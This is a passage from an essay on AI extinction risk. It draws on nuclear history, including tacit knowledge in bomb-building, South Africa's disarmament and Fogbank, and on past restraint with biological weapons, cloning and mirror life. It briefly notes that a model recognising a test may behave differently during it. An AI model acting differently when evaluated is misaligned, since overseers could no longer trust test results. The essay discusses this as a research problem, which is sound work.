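| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Above 10 per cent (2026) | Human extinction within a decade |
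| Max Tegmark | 90 per cent (2025) | Highly advanced AI threatening humanity |

Engels and colleagues report the first two, and PC Gamer reports the last. Hubinger gave his as a personal estimate in September 2026, after a colleague's resignation had drawn attention to the subject. He considered current models low-risk. Taken literally, 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

The Berkeley physicists could settle their disagreement because they shared a theory. Anyone who doubted Bethe's answer had to find a reaction that released more energy or a reason why the gas would lose less. The physicists could also put limits on what they had not measured, since a nucleus has a known size and a reaction can release only so much energy. AI researchers have no comparable laws for how a model's goals develop during training, or for how well people could control something more capable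 than themselves, so LeCun and Tegmark have no shared calculation they can check to find where they disagree. Experiments also help less with AI, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is therefore the judgement of someone who knows the field well, and it could be far too high or far too low. That uncertainty is no reason to ignore it, because someone who wants to go ahead with a dangerous project needs grounds for thinking the risk is small, and without a theory they also lack those grounds.

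Engineers in other industries provide such grounds in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Compton's rule, as Buck worded it, was to stop if calculation proved the danger too great.

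OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 during a pause in training its most capable models, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before staff could use a research model and another before its release. A safety case can show that a company has looked for known dangers and tested its safeguards, but without a theory of how models behave, it cannot provide the kind of limit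 that the physicists had.

OpenAI has gone further than the Manhattan Project in letting outsiders check its work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This answers part of Ord's criticism, though the assessors work on the company's premises and at its invitation.

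It does not answer his question about who has the right to accept the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, refuses. Unlike the driver, who asked first, Compton could hardly have asked the public in 1942 without revealing the project to Germany. AI companies do not have that excuse, because their employees already discuss the danger openly. Hubinger's estimate is also more than ten times the risk in the taxi.

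## Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Many people think the invention of the bomb is as irreversible as igniting the atmosphere would have been, because the knowledge of how to build one will always exist. A group of prominent American defence scholars compared the invention to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". If they are right, disarmament can only be temporary, since any state could use that knowledge to rearm.

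In a 1995 article, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996). In a shorter version for newspaper readers, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they called the view "largely wrong".

### The argument from tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics and published accounts of the bomb will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. If nobody designed or built a weapon for long enough (they suggest two generations), the last people with the skill would die without passing it on. Later engineers might still have the drawings and some old warheads, but these would leave out much of what the original builders knew. The engineers would have to work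 out the rest by trial and error, with no reason to expect this to be easier the second time.

Some archaeologists who make stone tools, for example, believe they have recovered the skill of Palaeolithic toolmakers. They had no instructions to follow and had to learn by practice, and nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as the original toolmakers did.

If nuclear weapons were uninvented in this sense, a state could still rearm, but it would have to repeat much of the original research. That would take years and a large staff, and other states might notice. The argument concerns the ability to build a bomb, not whether published knowledge is permanent.

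### Los Alamos and its designers

In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. Less than three years later Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff.

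Some of the staff at Los Alamos were there because the project had decided to purify its plutonium at the laboratory. Many of the others worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. The physicists had expected to get one major component from the army or navy, but ended up designing and testing it themselves. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. In 1944 it found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the specks it had studied earlier, and had to abandon its planned design for a plutonium bomb.

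The published physics of 1943 was not enough to build a bomb, but not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. Once someone had written down how reactor plutonium behaved, for example, later programmes could read it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that metallurgists and engineers may have supplied other explicit knowledge that the physicists lacked.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would explode. Even so, designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and they used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put this judgement into a secret textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten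 to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

Weapon designers had a reason to stress judgement, since they could use it to argue against a ban on nuclear tests. But the few who favoured a ban also thought judgement essential, and the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their programs could replace it. A more serious weakness in this evidence is that most of these people had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A larger, simpler bomb tolerates more error, and a state starting again would probably build one of those first.

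### Copies that took longer than the original

If drawings were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who count each programme from the start of full-scale development.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to copy |
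| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from spies |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on materials, but not on design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and plant data, but little on design |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. The stolen information let them try fewer approaches, but they still had to do the work on the one they chose.

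The British had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a working manual from memory. The British set out to copy the American bomb but had to change the design twice. In 1944 planners had expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

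Britain does not fit the thesis well. If a shortage of skilled people were the main obstacle, Britain, which had Los Alamos veterans, should have finished before the country that had only documents, but it took a year longer. This was partly because other British organisations would not release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. Every programme in the table also had to build plants to make that material, so the dates do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and say that nobody can use the record to calculate how long a bomb takes.

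Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is in one way a better test of whether written records are enough to build a bomb, because it could use fissile material that the United States had already made. It opened in 1952 with access to the written records of Los Alamos, and its first two tests failed. The first left the tower that held the bomb standing. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis cites these failures as evidence that competent people with all the documents still lacked the necessary skill. But Livermore had deliberately chosen new designs instead of repeating what Los Alamos had done. By contrast, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every foreign programme had succeeded at its first test.

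Pakistan may be the best evidence for the thesis. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, yet Pakistan still took several years to master part of the design. One official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, Pakistan had both the design and the material. However, this account relies on officials and newspapers, whereas historians have studied the British and Soviet programmes in detail.

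MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out several limits to their thesis. A future team would know that a bomb can work. It could find some of the necessary skills in nuclear power stations and industries that use explosives, which would probably outlast nuclear weapons. Crude bombs might also be much quicker to make. Almost every known programme treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal and took great care over it, but a group that bought fissile material might settle for something far less reliable. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned in the 1970s that making such a bomb would be easy. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment, which stressed how many different skills the group would need.

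### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore tested how much a newcomer could learn from published sources. In the spring of 1964 it asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. American analysts called the question of which country would get the bomb next the "Nth country" problem. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the surviving documents, reports that the team could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with its supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions would not give anything away.

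Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three. In April 1967 Dobson and Selden submitted their final design, a plutonium bomb, for a "hypothetical test". Dobson recalled James Frank, a senior weapon designer, telling them afterwards that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment proves much, because censors removed the laboratory's verdict from the published report. The surviving passages say that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the team's figures and that confidence in the predicted yield "would seem" unwarranted. The phrase "the same order of magnitude" could also describe a much weaker bomb. The later documents favour the physicists somewhat more. In one, Frank introduced their briefings by calling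 the experiment a success, and a State Department notice called the design "workable", but neither document explains what counted as success.

Even if the design would have worked, nobody built it. The report estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the job, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. The experiment weakens one part of the thesis, though. Weapon designers thought it took up to ten years to train a successor, yet newcomers produced at least a plausible design in three years. If tacit knowledge is a barrier to rearmament, it must be one mainly in the workshops and factories where people turn a design into a bomb.

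### Cheap centrifuges and bought equipment

Enrichment plants have also become easier to build. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning uranium gas so fast that the uranium-238 collects towards the wall. In a comparison quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says that the wartime plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he says, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

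Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state could develop the basic type without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He explains that the technology has stayed the same while countries' industries have improved. Kemp's evidence weakens the thesis that nuclear weapons can be uninvented more than the Nth Country Experiment does, because fissile material has been the largest obstacle to a bomb. It also means that during a long pause, weapon makers' special skills fade while general engineering skills, which nobody would want to uninvent, improve.

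Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they didn't. Iraq spent heavily on foreign equipment from the mid-1970s but had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi see this as evidence that a state can't buy the skill to use what it imports. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that Iraq's work on centrifuges also made little progress until several German engineers came to help. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so a lack of skill doesn't entirely explain the delay.

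Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iran's centrifuges kept destroying themselves even though its engineers had plenty of written information. It probably took the engineers weeks to discover that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine spinning so fast. The example shows that a small omission can stop a large programme, but also that tacit knowledge can become explicit, because the answer fits in a sentence once someone has found it.

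Manufacturers can also build skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a PCR machine. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. Such programmes fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to react.

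The value of that time depends on how likely inspectors are to discover the programme. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret programme. They would discover a one-year programme 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²) and a four-year programme 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). If the programme is so small that the monthly chance is only 1 per cent, they would discover a four-year programme just 38 per cent of the time. These monthly chances are invented, but Kemp says that secret centrifuge plants are enormously difficult to detect, so the extra years that a lack of skill adds may do little good.

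### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make at least one part of its nuclear weapons. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material that the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, needs to explode with its full force. In 2000 the government decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish old warheads, but by then it had lost nearly all its knowledge of how to make it, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The original plant had closed, its staff had kept poor records, and many of the scientists who understood the process had retired (Godsberg, in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*).

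Los Alamos later published an explanation, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The original process had relied on an impurity in the ingredients, which better purification then removed. The workers who ran the original process did not know that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left this detail out. MacKenzie and Spinardi had quoted a similar warning from inside the weapons programme, that its members had "never known enough about every detail to specify everything that may be important".

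People disagree about how much of the delay was due to lost skill. *Nuclear Weapons*, a Government Accountability Office audit from March 2009, found that the agency in charge had not adequately addressed one of the W76 programme's highest risks, which raised costs and caused delays. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the audit to mean that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The dispute was also political, because people who wanted the United States to build new warheads used Fogbank as evidence that it could not keep repairing the old ones.

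Fogbank shows that a country can lose the ability to make a warhead material in much less than two generations, even if it means to keep its weapons. But the United States recovered this ability within about nine years of deciding it needed to, using its existing weapons laboratories, experienced chemists and a large budget. A state that had scrapped its whole weapons programme would have to solve many such problems at once, without most of those resources.

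### Can a laboratory keep its skill without testing?

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a test ban might cause an "accidental uninvention". They had heard that during a three-year testing pause that began in 1958, staff came to trust their computer programs more and more, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

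The United States stopped testing again in 1992. The following year President Clinton ordered the Energy Department to stay ready to conduct a test within two to three years. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, as saying that the whole testing process "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". A 2021 Johns Hopkins University study also concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, since the test teams had dispersed and most of their equipment had fallen out of use. But the Energy Department estimated in 2017 that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it skipped some of the usual procedures. The main loss seems to be the ability to carry out a full scientific test, which takes many kinds of specialists.

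In 2012 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke revised the uninvention thesis by studying what the laboratories did instead of testing, which they call "repair". As Ritchie summarises their work, the government spent heavily on new research facilities and reorganised the laboratories around computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It also gave them a new purpose, "stockpile stewardship", which made looking after old weapons a respectable scientific career. On this account, ending testing need not mean losing weapons knowledge, because an institution can replace some of the old skills with new ones. But this takes continuing effort, and the knowledge starts to decay if the money or interest runs out.

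This makes the thesis less dependent on the deaths of a few dozen designers. It also leaves open whether the new experts' confidence is any better founded than that of their predecessors around 1960, which nobody can determine without a test.

### Taking a system apart

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, argues that a nuclear arsenal depends on a large system with four kinds of parts: materials, such as plants and warheads; skills; institutions, such as laboratories and military commands; and meanings, the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary or prestigious. The system lasts only as long as people keep all these parts working together. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the connections between the parts break, and harder still once the parts themselves disappear.

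Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making or using a technology but keeps everything it would need to start again. In strong decline, the plants are gone, the experts have retired or died, and perhaps the law forbids the work, so a later government has only fragments to start from.

Parts of the American system moved in this direction in the 1990s, although the government intended to keep a large arsenal. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main reason for having that arsenal. Senior officials lost interest, and nuclear work became a poor career choice for officers. Safety and environmental problems closed important plants, and by one official estimate, moving the work of the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, would take at least 12 years. Critics complained of "erosion by design". Congress and the government responded with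 inquiries and funding, and the decline stopped well short of disarmament.

Ritchie infers that a state that had really disarmed would find it very hard to stay ready to rearm, because its government would have to keep paying talented people to preserve skills it had promised never to use. This is plausible, but he admits it is speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed. South Africa, the closest case, had only a small arsenal. The American decline also took place in a country that still had thousands of warheads and so had little reason to hurry. A disarmed state that felt threatened might act much faster.

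A state can therefore dismantle the system to different degrees. If it dismantles its warheads but keeps the components, it could rebuild them quickly. Rebuilding would take longer if it had also destroyed its weapons plants, and longer still if it had no nuclear power stations or plants to make their fuel. Ritchie does not insist on giving up nuclear power, which is a source of low-carbon electricity, and the main nuclear treaties protect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. He accepts that a state determined to rearm, whatever the consequences, would probably succeed, so he thinks treaties should aim for "adequate" irreversibility rather than a guarantee.

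The meanings people attach to nuclear weapons may be the hardest part of the system to change, but they could do the most to prevent rearmament. Ritchie compares nuclear weapons with slavery, which a country like Britain would find very hard to make respectable again, even though people still know how it worked. But such a stigma can fade, and it is weakest in an emergency, when a government is most likely to want a bomb.

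Kemp also stresses motives, though he thinks most of the technical barriers have already gone. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and never built a bomb. Political scientists call this latency, meaning that a state has no weapon but could build one within a known time. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with the technology have stopped there, usually because they faced no serious threat and valued their ties with other countries more than a bomb.

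## Has anyone given up a dangerous technology?

South Africa built six atomic bombs and then took them apart. It is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons that it made itself. Three former Soviet republics gave up weapons they had inherited. Governments and scientists have also turned away from biological weapons, human cloning and other dangerous work. Most of those who gave up a technology kept much of the ability to return to it.

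### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme began in 1971 as a study of nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as construction, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the programme. A pilot plant near Pretoria produced its first bomb material, highly enriched uranium, in January 1978. By then the government wanted a deterrent. Other countries refused to sell it arms because of apartheid, and it feared the Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000.

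In April 1978, South Africa's government approved a three-stage strategy. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If the country came under threat, it would privately tell powers such as the United States, and if they still did not intervene, it would announce the bomb or test one underground. It never went beyond the first stage. The state arms company finished the first bomb at its new plant in December 1982 and then made fewer than one a year, limited by the supply of uranium. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The programme cost about $200 million over ten years, so a fairly small economy could afford a modest arsenal.

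By the end of the 1980s Cuban troops were leaving Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs, which had become a liability because South Africa wanted to end its isolation. Historians have often suggested another motive, that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its black successors. De Klerk closed the enrichment plant on 1 February 1990 and confirmed the dismantling order in writing on 26 February. Engineers began dismantling the first bomb that July. A year later South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by 6 September 1991 the last of the bomb uranium was back in the Atomic Energy Corporation's stores.

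Stumpf concludes that a state may disarm once the threat it armed itself against has gone. He also thinks outside pressure can backfire. In the 1970s the United States blocked fuel for two South African reactors that were open to international inspection, and so lost what little influence it had over the weapons programme.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require South Africa to disclose bombs it had already dismantled. The country left them out of its 1991 declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. IAEA inspectors still noticed "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to see everything.

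The inspectors then had to work out how much bomb material the pilot plant had made. In principle they could take the uranium-235 that went in and subtract what was lost or left in the waste. But the waste, stored in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, and nobody had measured it accurately. If the cylinders held 3,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure), an error of 2 per cent would hide 60 kilograms, about enough for one of South Africa's bombs. The IAEA compared the plant's operating records with its declared output for 21 months before it accepted the figures in September 1993. It did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010.

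South Africa never gave up the uranium. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts the stock at more than 800 kilograms when the country joined the treaty, over twice what the six bombs contained. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* now gives a range of 100 to 1,000 kilograms. A minister confirmed in 2024 that the country still had a stockpile but said its enrichment level was classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024). A government reply published by the People's Assembly states that the IAEA monitors the stockpile around the clock from Vienna and sends inspectors, sometimes without notice.

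The people are harder to account for. A 1993 law made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the corporation turned to civilian work. It used the building that had held the most sensitive part of the pilot plant to set up a laser method of enriching uranium for power stations. Nobody in South Africa has built a bomb for more than 35 years, so most of the designers must have retired or died, and much of their tacit knowledge has probably been lost. But the bombs were simple, and Stumpf thinks any reasonably advanced industrial country could make such weapons. South Africa has no enrichment plants today, but a government that wanted a few bombs might not need one, because it already has the enriched uranium whose supply used to hold up production. The IAEA monitors that uranium with cameras, so taking it would give other countries some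 warning.

### Inherited weapons and abandoned plans

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The three countries had handed all of them over to Russia by the end of 1996. They could not have fired the weapons, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, and none of them had ever had all the plants needed to build replacements for old warheads.

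Ukraine had missile factories and many nuclear engineers, but in 1994 it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in return for compensation and a promise by Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian bomb would have prevented either attack, but any government considering disarmament now has a reason to distrust such promises.

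Kazakhstan lost its nuclear weapons and some of its ability to build new ones, because in 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there and flew it out. Belarus has moved the other way. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), Russia is building facilities to station nuclear weapons there and has deployed a missile that can carry them. Belarus would again host the weapons without owning them, since they would belong to Russia.

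Sweden stopped before it built a bomb. Its military researchers started work soon after Hiroshima, and by the 1960s it had the reactors, uranium and engineers for a small arsenal. But the armed forces would have had to pay for the arsenal with money for aircraft and other conventional weapons, many members of the governing party were opposed, and Swedish leaders had some reason to think that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It has been able to build a bomb for most of the time since then but has not, which is good evidence that a country can stay in that position for a long time.

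States have often stopped short of building nuclear weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Only ten states, including South Africa, have built bombs, so at least 21 of these efforts ended without one. Some were little more than studies, and dropping those took little restraint.

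### The world's stockpile

The large arsenals have shrunk too. The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). That is a fall of 83 per cent, most of it in the 1990s.

Much of the material from dismantled warheads still exists. The United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from them, more than the number of intact warheads worldwide. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that countries held about 1,810 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium at the start of 2025, though some of it is civilian or subject to promises not to use it in weapons. The reductions therefore removed weapons much more than the ability to make them, and governments could reverse some of the reductions without making new plutonium.

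The total number of warheads is now falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling ones they had retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. This was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired and nothing replaced it. Kristensen had warned in a statement from the Federation of American Scientists (2025) that the era of reductions "is coming to an end".

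### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The country gave up little by doing so, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer countries, so the United States had more to gain than most from a world without them.

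The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this into a general ban but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, largely under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

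Cheating was easy to hide because a factory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons. The IAEA could look for missing uranium in South Africa, but inspectors can't account for bacteria this way because a few surviving cells can regrow a whole stock. In this respect, bacteria are more like model weights than warheads, since a single remaining copy of the weights can be used to make more.

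American leaders thought biological weapons were nearly useless while Soviet leaders thought they were worth a huge secret programme. A government judges a weapon's usefulness partly by the weapons it already has and by what it believes about its rivals. Some Soviet officials, for example, assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

### Engineered genes, cloned people and mirror life

Molecular biologists had far more to lose by stopping. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, and some worried they might create a new disease or give bacteria genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. Laboratories complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

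The scientists at Asilomar replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger and still ruled out a few experiments. Biologists accepted this partly because they could do many of the same experiments more safely in weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. It also helped that the field was small and that a scientist who broke the rules would struggle to publish the result. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared diseases did not appear, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can stop for seven months to work out precautions, but not that they would give up a valuable technology for good.

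Restraint has lasted longer with human reproductive cloning. Since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, they have cloned many other mammals, including monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Dozens of countries ban the practice. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts cloning and the genetic manipulation of people among the economically valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, although they have not explicitly coordinated. She notes that a scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

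Few people would gain much from human cloning, however. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so the first human trials would probably have caused many miscarriages and deaths. Most couples who cannot conceive have alternatives, such as in vitro fertilisation and donors. A clinic could clone a child in secret, since only a genetic test would reveal it, but it would have to give up the fame that is one of the main reasons to try. A country that does without cloning also doesn't fall behind its rivals militarily.

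Scientists are trying to give up mirror life before anyone can make it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss it too. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had earlier hoped to make a mirror bacterium, warned in the journal Science that one could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought it was at least a decade away, and they asked researchers not to make one.

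The warning about mirror life came when very few people had anything to lose by heeding it. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. For now, trying to build such a cell would take rare skills and large orders of unusual ingredients, which suppliers could notice. As methods improve, it will take less skill and fewer such orders, and no treaty covers mirror life specifically. If the restraint holds, people will have avoided developing the ability to build mirror life rather than given it up.

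### Does restraint last only where a technology is of little use?

One possible explanation for these cases is that restraint lasts only where people give up little. South Africa's bombs had become a liability, the United States had better weapons than biological ones, cloning had a tiny market, and biologists resumed work on engineered DNA once they saw how valuable it was. If that explanation is right, these cases give little reason to expect restraint with a technology that makes money.

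Maas thinks hindsight makes this explanation look stronger than it is. The dangerous weapons that states built are much better known than the ones they dropped, and later writers assume that anything abandoned could never have worked. His examples of dropped projects include radiological "death dust", weather control and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller with the force of ten billion tons of TNT. Governments abandoned some of these projects because of cost or infighting, but in a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Some restraint has rested on a mistake, as when investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

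AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has tried to find cases that the objection cannot explain. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology and held back because of harm to others. South Africa would not qualify, because it expected to benefit from disarming. The table gives the three cases the group has investigated, with rough estimates from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

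| Technology | Who held back | Value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate | International organisations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents added to the fear |
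| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Boards take the blame for harm in a trial but not for deaths from delay |

If these figures are even roughly right, people have held back from technologies of enormous value, so the objection is wrong as it stands. But most of that value would have gone to the public. The members of an ethics board would not have become rich or powerful by approving a trial, and countries that closed nuclear power stations could burn coal and gas instead. A narrower objection still holds, which is that restraint seldom lasts when the people deciding would gain a great deal by going ahead. By the table's estimates, restraint can also kill people, since caution about vaccine trials may have caused more deaths than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima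 and Nagasaki.

Such collections also don't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study, but he did not try to count the dangerous technologies that people built anyway.

He doubts that AI has the features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects needed many years of work before they could earn anything, depended on a single institution that could cancel them, or repelled the public. Several AI companies compete, and they can sell each model while they work on the next. The people deciding whether to continue also stand to gain the most, which wasn't true in any of AI Impacts' three cases.

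Grace uses the argument about usefulness to reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would probably destroy the world, including the people who built it, it is worth less than nothing to them, so there is no economic pressure to build it. They might still build it by mistake. Her argument can deter only developers who believe in the danger, and an AI company can earn a great deal of money before it finds out whether the danger is real.

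## Could AI be undeveloped?

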